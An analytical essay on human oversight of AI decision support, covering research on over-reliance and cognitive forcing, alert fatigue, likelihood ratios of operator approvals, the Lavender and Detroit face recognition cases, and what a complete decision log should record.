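Experiments like these are uncommon. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or similar terms. A second search, for phrases such as "user interview" or "human feedback", narrowed these to 253. Three people scored each of the 253 and found that 16 were off topic and 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254, had tested a method on people.

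The true share is probably higher, because the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned "forty nurses" but none of the search phrases, and nobody read the other 18,001 papers to check. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share only to 7 per cent. But they also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of about 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five had evaluated a method with users. The two surveys cover different sets of papers, but by either count most methods reach buyers without being tested on people.

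Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether an explanation seemed good. The chatbot experiment shows why such ratings are not enough, since people most often gave up a correct answer when using the higher-rated interface.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, notes that explanations help people understand advice but that studies have often reported over-reliance as a result. Explanations do not always have this effect. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that people accept wrong advice when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth, so an explanation helps if it makes a mistake easy to spot. An operator can compare a heat map with the camera image in a second or two and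 see that the bright patch lies on empty water, but has no similarly quick way to check a list of 12 Shapley shares.

### Judging first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing is the name for designs that interrupt a person's quick first reaction and make them think before they continue. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI advice was common, for example checklists and the "diagnostic time-out", a pause in which a doctor reconsiders a diagnosis. The usual reference for AI advice is *To Trust or to Think* (2021), in which Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos showed photographs of meals to 199 online volunteers. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave advice and reasons, and was wrong on a quarter of the meals. In the ordinary designs, the advice appeared at once. The forcing designs held it back in one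 of three ways:

- **Judge first.** Participants made their own choice, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait.** The advice appeared after 30 seconds, during which the screen said that the AI was processing the image.
- **Ask.** The advice appeared only if participants clicked a button.

When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people followed it in 64 per cent of cases with the ordinary designs and 48 per cent with the forcing designs. Correct answers rose from 8 to 27 per cent. But people with no AI got 49 per cent right on the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. For the full decision, which included the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, and that difference could be due to chance. None of the three forcing designs was clearly better than the others.

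Forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. Across all the meals, people found the ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forcing and 56 per cent without it. Since forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, it must have lowered accuracy by roughly five points on the rest. A forcing step is therefore more useful if the system is often wrong, or if accepting bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice. The second condition is easy to defend when the decision is whether to strike a building with people inside, but harder when a station might let a dangerous boat through.

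According to the abstract, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the detailed figures show a weaker pattern. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), while the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system again were too small to rule out chance. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more than others, so the same step could reduce over-reliance in some operators but have little effect on others.

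Later work supports forcing in general but shows that its effect depends on the particular step. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before accepting its draft. One group was asked to identify assumptions hidden in the plan, another was asked how the result would differ if a key step changed, a third was given both prompts, and a fourth was given neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental load, although participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that combining prompts may not help and may even do harm. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give to language models, cites work in which forcing may have made over-reliance worse.

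A forcing step might ask the operator "What would a fishing boat look like on these sensors?" before showing the score. A station that wanted such a step would have to test it on its own operators, using alerts known to be wrong, and could not rely on their opinion of it. Adding two more questions could make the result worse.

Professionals may tolerate more friction than online volunteers do. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate it, but thinks consumers usually abandon systems that demand mental effort. An operator has to use the station's software, but can still respond to its prompts without thinking.

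### Soldiers, police officers and clinicians

Most of the evidence on explanations comes from studies of lay people. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (McAreavey, Liu and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of 126 quantitative user studies of explanations, of which 110 recruited lay people and only 6 recruited solely technical or subject experts.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the experiment closest to military targeting, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?*. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets had 10 seconds or less for each aircraft. They gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer, much as in the judge-first design. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under with some university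 education, who had done the same task in an earlier nine-country survey.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the difference. Skill at the task is another possible reason, since cadets were right in 77 per cent of practice rounds and the public in 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores may not remove the whole effect of skill.

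Both groups also appeared to reject correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret because it probably includes cadets who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change. Each cadet had five easier rounds and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each, which makes about 524 rounds with AI advice in all, close to the 516 that Kahn and colleagues count. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

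Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. Members of the public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases. Neither group received an explanation for any individual piece of advice, so the experiment is evidence about over-reliance among future officers but not about the effect of explanations.

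Explanations had no measurable effect on whether Dutch police officers trusted and followed an AI system's recommendations. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen presented 124 officers with scenarios of a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended where to wait for them. Some recommendations agreed with the officers' professional intuition and others went against it. Some also came with a simple explanation. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuition, with or without an explanation. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found a similar preference among psychologists who used AI to help assess patients.

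This tendency offers some protection against absurd advice, but good advice may also have no effect when the operator most needs it. Work with the Colombian police by González, De Martini and colleagues gives an example. Some groups report crime more often than others, and officers who overlook this predict too much crime in the groups that report more. An algorithm that corrected for the difference did not improve predictions, because those officers overrode its corrections. If an operator at the coastal station already suspects boats from a certain harbour, a counterfactual showing that the harbour should not matter may not change the operator's judgement.

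Expertise does not always protect people from bad advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call medical help or the police for people in a mental health crisis. Without AI advice, their choices showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, their choices stayed unbiased. This suggests that the station's alerts should describe what is unusual about a boat without recommending interception.

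*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers. When the AI gave a wrong label, the tutors went wrong in 66 per cent of cases and the volunteers in 75.5 per cent. When the AI added written reasoning, the groups no longer differed significantly. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) studied predictive policing with retired police officers as participants. Explanations that combined text and pictures raised the officers' trust in the system but did not improve their decisions.

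Results from lay volunteers thus indicate what kinds of error professionals make, but not how often they make them. Wrong advice misleads trained people too, and there are signs that prose persuades them. The 48 per cent over-reliance in the carbohydrate experiment does not predict the rate for an experienced radar operator, who may follow bad advice less often and reject good advice more often. None of these experiments involved serving intelligence analysts or put anyone under the pressure of a real operation. Kahn and colleagues add that an organisation can itself cause over-reliance if it instructs staff, through its procedures, to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants.

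### Repeated warnings

Buçinca's volunteers finished in about 15 minutes and the West Point cadets in 12. Operators may see the same screen for years, which gives them time to habituate, or respond less to something that recurs without consequence. The best-known example comes from hospitals, where software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions when they prescribe, and they can cancel the order or override the warning. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of safety alerts.

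A doctor who overrides a drug warning may be right to do so, for example if the patient has taken both drugs together for years without harm. But if most warnings are irrelevant, doctors have good reason to expect the next one to be too, and may dismiss it before reading it. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent with each additional reminder in the same visit. It also fell as the share of repeated reminders grew. The researchers found no evidence that the response to a newly introduced alert declined over time, so the number of reminders and their repetition seem to have mattered more than months of use.

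At the coastal station, a fishing boat whose radar track drops out and returns might trigger six alerts in one evening. If the operator has to tick "I have checked the camera image" each time, they will probably check less carefully on the sixth alert than on the first. The hospital evidence supports merging repeated alerts about the same boat and reserving the forcing step for interceptions, although none of these studies tested that arrangement on threat assessment systems.

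People can also lose interest in explanations. McAreavey and colleagues installed a smart radiator valve in ten homes for seven weeks and gave the 18 residents charts of what the heating system had learned about their preferences. They also secretly fed the system false data to imitate an attacker. The model was simple, with only two parameters, but the residents made limited use of the charts, although some used them to work out what had gone wrong. Home heating differs from a watch room, where operators look at the screen as part of their job. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that people will read an explanation just because it is available.

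### An explanation for the operator and one for the reviewer

Operators use explanations to decide quickly, while reviewers use them to check the system, and a design that suits one purpose can hinder the other. Ghosh and colleagues mention designs that deliberately leave out part of the AI's reasoning so that the user has to work out the rest. These designs can reduce over-reliance, but a reviewer would need the missing part. A reviewer checking an explanation a year later also needs its baseline, settings and full list of Shapley shares, but these would slow the operator down and may go unread.

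A system can show different people different displays, as in the layered scheme of Preece and colleagues. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* recommends written reasons for trainees, confidence figures with counterfactuals for senior analysts, and a summary with a detailed audit trace for commanders. The recommendation for trainees is odd, because the paper's own experiment found that novices were the ones who trusted written reasons too much. A trainee at the coastal station might do better with a display that shows the two inputs that most affected the assessment and lets the trainee change them. The system could save the full explanation for the reviewer.

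Reviewers can also be persuaded. Nguyen and colleagues describe their task as auditing after an incident, so the people who gave up correct judgements after talking to the chatbot were in a role close to the reviewer's. An investigator who asks a language model to explain a past alert could make the same mistake. The remedy used in other experiments is to form a judgement before seeing the advice, which is at least easier for a reviewer who has weeks than for an operator who has seconds.

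Judging before seeing the AI's score is also the forcing step that best serves both purposes. It may reduce over-reliance, and it gives the reviewer a first answer to compare with the final one. Nguyen and colleagues could count how often people abandoned correct judgements only because they had recorded both answers. But the first answer may not be independent of the system. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes experiments in which people classified tissue samples with the help of an AI that made a consistent mistake, and then classified more samples alone. Earlier work had found that people kept making the AI's mistake after the advice stopped, and the new experiments found that warning them about AI error reduced this effect. An operator who has spent a year with a model that confuses glare with boats may likewise make that mistake before seeing the score.

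## What a recorded approval shows

The file on the fishing vessel may contain nothing about the operator's judgement except a name and the words "approved 21:04". How well that line shows that a person checked the alert depends on what the operator had to do to produce it and how often the same operator approves wrong alerts.

### From a click to a second opinion

Confirmation steps differ in how much evidence of a real check they leave behind. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

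| Step | What the record proves | What may still have happened |
|---|---|---|
| A click | Someone using the operator's account approved the interception at 21:04 | The operator never looked at the camera image |
| An acknowledged warning | The screen showed a warning and the operator closed it | The operator closed it unread |
| A typed reason | The operator entered a ground for the decision | The operator copied it from the alert, or decided first and found the reason afterwards |
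| A judgement entered before the AI's | What the operator thought before seeing the score | The operator guessed, knowing that a second chance would follow |
| A second person's separate judgement | Two people reached the same conclusion | Both relied on the same bad image |

An acknowledged warning mainly lets a reviewer rule out the excuse that nobody told the operator. It is weak evidence that the operator took the warning into account. In a letter about police use of face recognition, the ACLU of Maryland, a civil liberties group, reports that in most of the known wrongful arrests based on a false match, police made the arrest despite having received a written warning about such matches. Those cases overstate how often warnings fail, because an arrest that a warning prevented leads to no lawsuit. They do show that a serious mistake can still happen with a warning on file. Bypassed warnings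 come up again in the Minab strike.

A typed reason is more useful to a reviewer if it contains something that the alert did not. "No transponder, heading for port" only repeats what was on the screen, but a reviewer can check "No nets or floats on deck in the 21:02 image" against the photograph. The reviewer can also look at the operator's other entries, since the same sentence under 40 approvals suggests that the operator was pasting it. A well-written reason is little proof that the operator considered the alert, because operators can now have a language model write a plausible one in a second.

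Judging each boat before seeing its score, one of the cognitive forcing steps, keeps the score from influencing the operator's first answer. But an operator who sees only flagged boats already knows that each one scored above the threshold. The station could hide this by mixing in some boats that scored below it.

### The likelihood ratio of an approval

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an approval supports the system's recommendation:

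likelihood ratio = chance of approval when the system is right ÷ chance of approval when the system is wrong

A ratio of 1 means that the operator approves right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, so an approval carries no information about whether a recommendation is right. To account for an approval, a reviewer takes the odds that the recommendation was right before considering the approval and multiplies them by the ratio.

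Suppose 90 per cent of the station's recommendations are right, which is odds of 9 to 1. One operator approves 98 per cent of the right ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The ratio is 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.09, and the odds rise to 9.8 to 1. A more careful operator approves 95 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. That ratio is 4.75, and the odds rise to almost 43 to 1. Over 1,000 recommendations, the two operators would produce these results:

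| | Careless operator | Careful operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations approved, out of 900 | 882 | 855 |
| Wrong recommendations approved, out of 100 | 90 | 20 |
| All approvals | 972 | 875 |
| Share of approvals that are right | 91% | 98% |

The careless operator's approval raises confidence by less than one percentage point. The careful operator prevents 70 more wrong interceptions but also rejects 27 more real threats, so a station has to decide whether that trade-off is acceptable.

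The share of flagged boats that are real threats matters as much as the operator. If that share were only 10 per cent, which is plausible where real threats are rare, the careless operator's approval would raise confidence that a boat was a threat to 11 per cent. The careful operator's approval would raise it to about 35 per cent, so nearly two in three of that operator's approvals would still be wrong.

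Ratios close to 1 occur in practice. In the drone-alert experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, 70 per cent of the verdicts were right. By a rough calculation from the reported percentages, people who used the chatbot accepted about 93 per cent of the right verdicts and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 1.2. The ratio was about 1.3 for people who used the dashboard and about 1.1 for those who saw only the verdict. In all three groups, an acceptance would have raised a reviewer's confidence in the verdict from 70 per cent to 76 at most.

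### Measuring operators with planted cases

A reviewer can calculate the approval rate from an ordinary log, but not the likelihood ratio, because nobody knew at the time which recommendations were wrong. If the system's accuracy is known, a reviewer can still identify a careless operator from the approval rate. When 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong and an operator approves 97.2 per cent of everything, at least 7.2 per cent of all recommendations were both wrong and approved. The operator therefore approved at least 72 of every 100 wrong recommendations, so the ratio cannot be higher than about 1.4. A lower approval rate does not show that an operator is careful. A rate of 87.5 per cent could belong to the careful operator in the table or to someone who rejects one recommendation in eight at random.

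To measure the ratio itself, the station can mix test alerts, whose answers it already knows, with real ones. Airport security software similarly inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The test alerts would need to include both wrong and right recommendations. The station could replay the track of a known fishing boat with a high score as a wrong one, and the track of a boat on which a patrol once found contraband as a right one. The software would have to cancel any approval of a test alert before an order reached a patrol crew.

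Small tests give imprecise estimates. If an operator approves 2 of 10 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly lie between 6 and 51 per cent. With 10 of 50, the range narrows to between 11 and 33 per cent. Even then, an operator who approves 95 per cent of right recommendations could be from about 3 to more than 8 times as likely to approve a right recommendation as a planted error. At one planted error a week, an operator would take almost a year to see 50. Pooling a team's results is faster but hides a member who approves everything.

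The results may also overstate how well the operator catches errors. People who know that tests are frequent may look harder, and the station can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. An operator who catches every false alert caused by glare may still miss the first one caused by a new kind of radar reflector. A good average does not prove that the operator took care at 21:04 on the evening in question, perhaps at the end of a double shift. It does help the reviewer judge how much weight this person's approvals usually deserve, which a recorded name and time do not.

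### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The best-known dispute about quick approvals concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used during the war in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that, in the first weeks of the war, the army did not require officers to check thoroughly why the system had chosen a person or to examine the raw intelligence, and that one officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* quotes an officer who reported having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

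The officers put the system's error rate at about 10 per cent. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample and found 90 per cent accuracy, after which the army approved extensive use. The worked example starts from the same figure, so it can be used to estimate how much a check of the target's sex could add. Suppose that all real militants were men and that one in ten of the people marked wrongly was a woman. The check would then let through everyone marked correctly and 90 per cent of those marked wrongly, and confidence would rise from 90 to 91 per cent. Even if half of the people marked wrongly were women, it would rise only to about 95 per cent. The 90 per cent figure also covers only whether the person belonged to an armed group, so a reviewer of a strike on a home would have to establish separately who else was inside.

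The army (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The army repeated the denial after Abraham and Rachel Shor released *NAZA*, a film about the strikes. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* that the army says AI has never independently selected targets and that operational commanders decide whether to strike. The army added that the interviewees had mostly described early intelligence work and not the much longer process of planning and approval.

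The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The army cites directives, which people do not always follow, while the officers describe what they did. The officers may also have spent 20 seconds on one stage of a review, with others carrying out a longer stage afterward. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. But the accounts cannot both be right about whether someone examined the intelligence on each person before the strike.

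A log containing only names, times and the word "approved" could not settle this, because it would look the same whichever account was true. A more detailed log might settle it. If it showed that officers opened each file, left the raw intelligence closed and approved 20 seconds later, it would confirm their description of that stage. The army could then answer only by producing records of a proper examination at another stage. Short times are better evidence than long ones, because nobody can study an intelligence file in 20 seconds, but an officer who took 20 minutes may have spent most of that time on something else.

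Even a careful approval covers only one strike. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or almost 430 a day. In *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that at that rate, a human signature on each strike reveals little about who is being killed, why, or on what scale. Ben Daniel is a fierce critic of the war and accuses Israel of genocide in the commentary, but the point about records does not depend on that. If each form gives the expected civilian deaths from a single strike, no officer who signs one has approved the total. A reviewer has to add up the expected deaths across the forms and find out who, if anyone, was responsible for the total.

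### When the second judgement depends on the first

A second approver should make errors rarer, but how much rarer depends on what that person looks at. The Jerusalem Post describes such an arrangement for tunnels, rockets and other sites that Israeli software proposes as targets. An intelligence analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds those that pass to a "target bank".

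If two careful operators judge the same boat separately and their mistakes are unrelated, a reviewer can multiply their ratios. This raises the odds from 9 to 1 to about 203 to 1, or 99.5 per cent confidence. The second operator might instead see the first one's approval and tend to go along with it, accepting 99 per cent of the right recommendations that reach them and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The second approval then raises confidence only from 97.7 to 97.9 per cent, although the file contains two signatures in both cases.

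The arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit shows how a second judgement can depend on the first without anyone noticing. Face recognition software wrongly matched Williams's driving licence photograph with an image of a shoplifter. Someone viewing a photo lineup then picked him out. On paper, a human had confirmed the machine's result. But the software had searched a large collection of photographs for a face like the shoplifter's, so even an innocent person it selected was likely to look like the shoplifter. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* calls a lineup based only on such a match "rigged" and says that the practice led to every wrongful arrest in Detroit that involved the technology. The ACLU represented Williams, but its reasoning about lineups is sound.

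Some invented figures illustrate how large the effect can be. Suppose a witness picks the culprit out of a lineup 80 per cent of the time. If police found an innocent suspect through a tip about a car, the witness might pick that person 10 per cent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. If software chose the innocent suspect for looking like the culprit, the witness might pick that person 60 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.3. If the odds that the suspect is the culprit start out even, an identification raises the probability to 89 per cent in the first case and 57 per cent in the second.

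A judge's approval can depend on the same match. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of the warrant request. If so, the magistrate's signature shows only that the detective's version justified an arrest.

### What Detroit changed

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the settlement, in which the city did not admit liability. It requires the police to follow new rules, several of which aim to make the later checks independent of the match:

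- Police may not arrest anyone, or ask for a warrant, on the strength of a match alone or a match plus a lineup. They need additional independent and reliable evidence.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must make sure that reliable evidence other than the match points to the suspect.
- Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup. The officer who presents it must not know which person is the suspect, and nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition.
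- The report on a match must disclose any editing of the image and anything about it that makes the result less reliable, such as poor light or a partly hidden face.

The police may now use the technology only for serious crimes such as robbery, sexual assault and homicide, so they could not use it to search for a shoplifter.

The rules also require more signatures. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each match. Before an arrest, two commanding officers must approve in writing, on a form with boxes for "approved" and "denied" and a list of possible further evidence, such as a DNA match or witness statements. The list is more useful to a reviewer than the approval boxes, because each ticked item refers to something the reviewer can check. The examiners' signatures are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The second examiner has to corroborate the first one's lead, but the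 rules don't require the second to compare faces without knowing which one the first chose. The EU's two-person rule for some biometric systems, by contrast, requires separate verification.

The settlement also required the police department's own Civil Rights Division to audit past cases within 180 days. The auditors had to use a log of face recognition requests, which began in February 2017, to find every arrest or warrant up to 10 August 2023 that followed a match. For each one, they had to establish whether police had held a lineup, whether there was a separate ground for the arrest, such as an outstanding warrant, and what independent evidence supported it. If the only basis was a match, or a match and a lineup, the department had to notify the prosecutor. The ACLU (2024) explains that prosecutors may then pass the information to defence lawyers, who could use it to help clear their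 clients.

The audit examines what evidence existed apart from the match, which signatures cannot show. It was possible only because the log went back more than six years. The new rules require the police to keep an audit trail for at least one year, which would be far too short for a similar exercise. The audit clause also does not require the department to publish the results or inform the people it arrested.

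### Blame and deterrence

Critics argue that confirmation steps move blame from the organisation to the operator. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame for a failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash, although they had little control over the system. At the coastal station, the operator is named in the record of the interception, while the names of whoever set the threshold at 0.80 or decided how many alerts one person should handle are probably recorded elsewhere, if at all.

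The Lavender case lends some support to the objection. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, suggests that hurried checks probably resulted from a mixture of over-reliance on the software, pressure to produce targets, and fatigue. One of the officers in the Arab News report recalls superiors shouting at them to bring more targets. A reviewer who had only the approval log would think the officer who took 20 seconds was careless, and would see no sign of the superiors. Several experts quoted in +972 Magazine stress that people made the decisions in Gaza, including the chain of command that determined how officers used the software.

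Recording operators' names with their approvals can make them more careful, since a careless operator has nothing to fear from an anonymous approval. In Detroit, the new rules treat any violation as major misconduct, with dismissal as the penalty, and the written approval of two commanders makes it harder to leave a detective with all the blame. But deterrence works only if operators expect someone to look at their approvals. If nobody looks until a disaster, the threat is too remote to affect how an operator handles the hundredth alert of a shift. Planted cases would deter carelessness better because they give frequent feedback before any harm occurs.

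Named approval can also push operators to approve alerts they should reject. If an operator rejects an alert and the boat turns out to be carrying explosives, the file will show one person overruling the system. If the operator approves and the boat is carrying only fish, the operator can put part of the blame on the system. An operator who thinks mainly about blame will therefore approve, and the likelihood ratio will fall. To counter this, managers would have to examine wrong approvals as seriously as wrong rejections.

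Whether it is fair to blame an operator depends partly on facts that a reviewer can check. Suppose an operator had 120 alerts in an eight-hour shift, or four minutes for each, and a proper check takes six. The operator could not have done the job as the rules require, and the fault lies with whoever planned the shift. If there were only 20 alerts and the operator approved each in five seconds, the operator has more to explain. The Williams lawsuit named the police chief and the city as defendants along with the detective. The ACLU says that the city had no policy on face recognition at the time and had not trained its officers on the dangers of misusing it. White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports that the city agreed to pay $300,000.

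The objection is a good reason to record more than the operator's approval, but it doesn't justify leaving that approval out. If the record doesn't name the operator, a reviewer cannot ask the operator what happened, and the operator cannot point to the shift plan. The same file should also include the approvals of the people who chose the threshold, the staffing and the time allowed.

### More demanding steps for graver actions

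No station can ask two people to study every alert, so designers often propose tiers, in which the confirmation step becomes more demanding as the possible harm grows. A simple rule shows why this makes sense. Acting is justified when confidence in the recommendation exceeds

harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly doing nothing)

If calling an innocent boat on the radio does a quarter as much harm as ignoring a real threat, the station needs to be only 20 per cent confident that the boat is a threat before calling. If firing on an innocent boat is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding fire, it needs to be 99 per cent confident before firing. If 90 per cent of recommendations are right, the radio call needs no further check. One careful approval raises confidence to 98 per cent, which is still too low to fire, but a second, separate one raises it to 99.5 per cent,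 which is enough. Two careless approvals would leave confidence at about 91 per cent, so extra approvals help only if each represents a real check. People will disagree about the harms, and the law may forbid an attack whatever the calculation shows, but writing the figures down lets a reviewer challenge them.

Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, propose tiers for AI agents that help banks and similar firms respond to cyberattacks. A person reviews actions that are irreversible or high-impact, and those in which the system has low confidence. In their example, an email that appears to come from a client asks for a transfer of €184,000. The system rates the severity as medium and its confidence as 0.71, and assigns the case to the second tier of human review. It recommends holding the payment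 and drafting a notice to the regulator, both of which staff can undo. The reviewer receives a finding with references to the email, the security alert and the client's usual writing style.

Fatouros and colleagues have published a plan for evaluating the design but no results. In their example, the severity and confidence come from the same system that the reviewer is supposed to check, so a system that underrates a danger could also send it to a lighter tier. Basing the tier on the action avoids this problem. A coastal station can decide in advance that, however the system rates the boat, every interception requires the reviewer to enter a judgement before seeing the score, and any use of force requires a second person who has not seen the first one's answer.

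Tiers also need safeguards against changes made by the people who run them. According to Fortune (2024), Israel historically allowed assassinations only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative. The officers in the Arab News report say that several people used to discuss each target and that a legal adviser signed off, until pressure for speed grew after the attack of 7 October 2023. The army says that its legal policy did not change during the war. To test that statement, a reviewer would need the approvals and a dated record of every change to the approval rules, naming the person who ordered it.

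## What a complete log contains and how its integrity is checked

The station's interaction log records, in time order, what the system received, computed and displayed, and what the operator did. A decision record, such as the one for the fishing vessel, contains the log entries for one decision, along with the data, model version, explanation and approval behind it. A reviewer has to know whether this record is complete and whether anyone has altered it.

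### The decision record for the boat

With some invented details, a complete record of the interception might look like this:

| Field | Entry for the boat | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their age | Radar track from 20:51 to 21:03; camera image from 21:02; no transponder signal, receiver working; a tip about smugglers, four days old | What did the station know? |
| Versions | Model 3.2, in service since 2 May; threshold of 0.80, with the date and the name of the person who set it | What did the system compute? |
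| Score | 0.87 at 21:03:05 | What did the system compute? |
| Explanation | "No transponder signal, heading for the port", with the Shapley shares, baseline and program settings | What did the system compute? |
| Screen | A picture of the alert as it appeared from 21:03:10 to 21:04:02 | What did the operator see? |
| Warnings | "Glare in camera image", on screen for two seconds | What did the operator see? |
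| Operator's actions | Opened the camera image at 21:03:15, closed it at 21:03:21, typed a reason at 21:03:50, approved at 21:04:02 | What did the operator do, and why? |
| Options rejected | Calling the boat by radio; waiting for another camera image | What did the operator do, and why? |
| Authority | The standing order on interceptions and the operator's appointment, both in force that evening | Under what authority? |
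| Outcome | Order to the patrol at 21:05, boarding at 21:40, fishing vessel, complaint from the crew | What followed? |

The picture of the screen is useful because the recorded score and explanation don't show whether the reasons were visible at once or only after scrolling, or whether a large red bar drew attention away from the warning about glare. The rejected options matter because an interception is easier to justify if the operator had no milder choice. In this case a radio call was possible, and a reviewer would ask why the operator didn't try it.

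The station also needs to log the alerts that operators reject and, for boats that trigger no alert, at least their scores. A log of approvals alone contains every wrong interception but none of the threats that the station missed.

When the outcome changes, for example because contraband the patrol reported turns out to be fishing bait, the station should add a new entry and leave the old one unchanged. Fatouros and colleagues handle corrections this way in their cybersecurity design, where each correction refers back to the original event. In Seck's design, the software logs each step it chooses, and the reason, before carrying it out. It also logs when a case reaches a human reviewer and when that person approves it, rejects it or runs out of time.

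### Following each item to its source

Provenance is the set of links from each item in a record to its source. The design by Fatouros and colleagues links every finding to its evidence, the searches and software tools that produced it, and the model version. The prototype in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* labels log entries with identifiers for the model, the dataset and the place of use, so an auditor can list every approval to deploy a model in a particular setting. For the boat, a reviewer could follow such links from the score of 0.87 to whoever approved model 3.2.

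The links have to continue into databases upstream of the AI. Suppose the operator looked the boat up in a national vessel register and found no entry because a clerk had never processed the owner's renewal. The station's log would accurately show that the operator queried the register at 21:03 and received the answer "not registered". To discover the unprocessed renewal, a reviewer would also need the register's own history, which another agency keeps.

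A search made ten seconds before the decision can return a fact that nobody has checked for five years. Each database item in the log therefore needs two dates, when the station fetched the information and when someone last confirmed it.

Links can also stop leading to the evidence the operator saw. Fatouros and colleagues store references to sensitive evidence instead of copies where they can, which keeps the evidence from spreading through many files. But if the agency corrects the register the following week, a reference will lead the reviewer to the corrected entry. A reference to a London police watchlist would usually stop working after a day, once the force had deleted the list. The station must either copy the few values that affected the decision or make sure that the upstream database keeps its old versions.

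### An experiment on what a record can answer

In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) tested how much the contents of a record matter. The proposed software takes a request, lists the possible ways to carry it out, removes those that break a rule and ranks the rest. It saves a "decision artifact" containing the options and the reasons for each rejection and for the final choice. Chernov compared this artifact with an admission log, which control software keeps when it accepts or rejects a single proposed change to a computer system.

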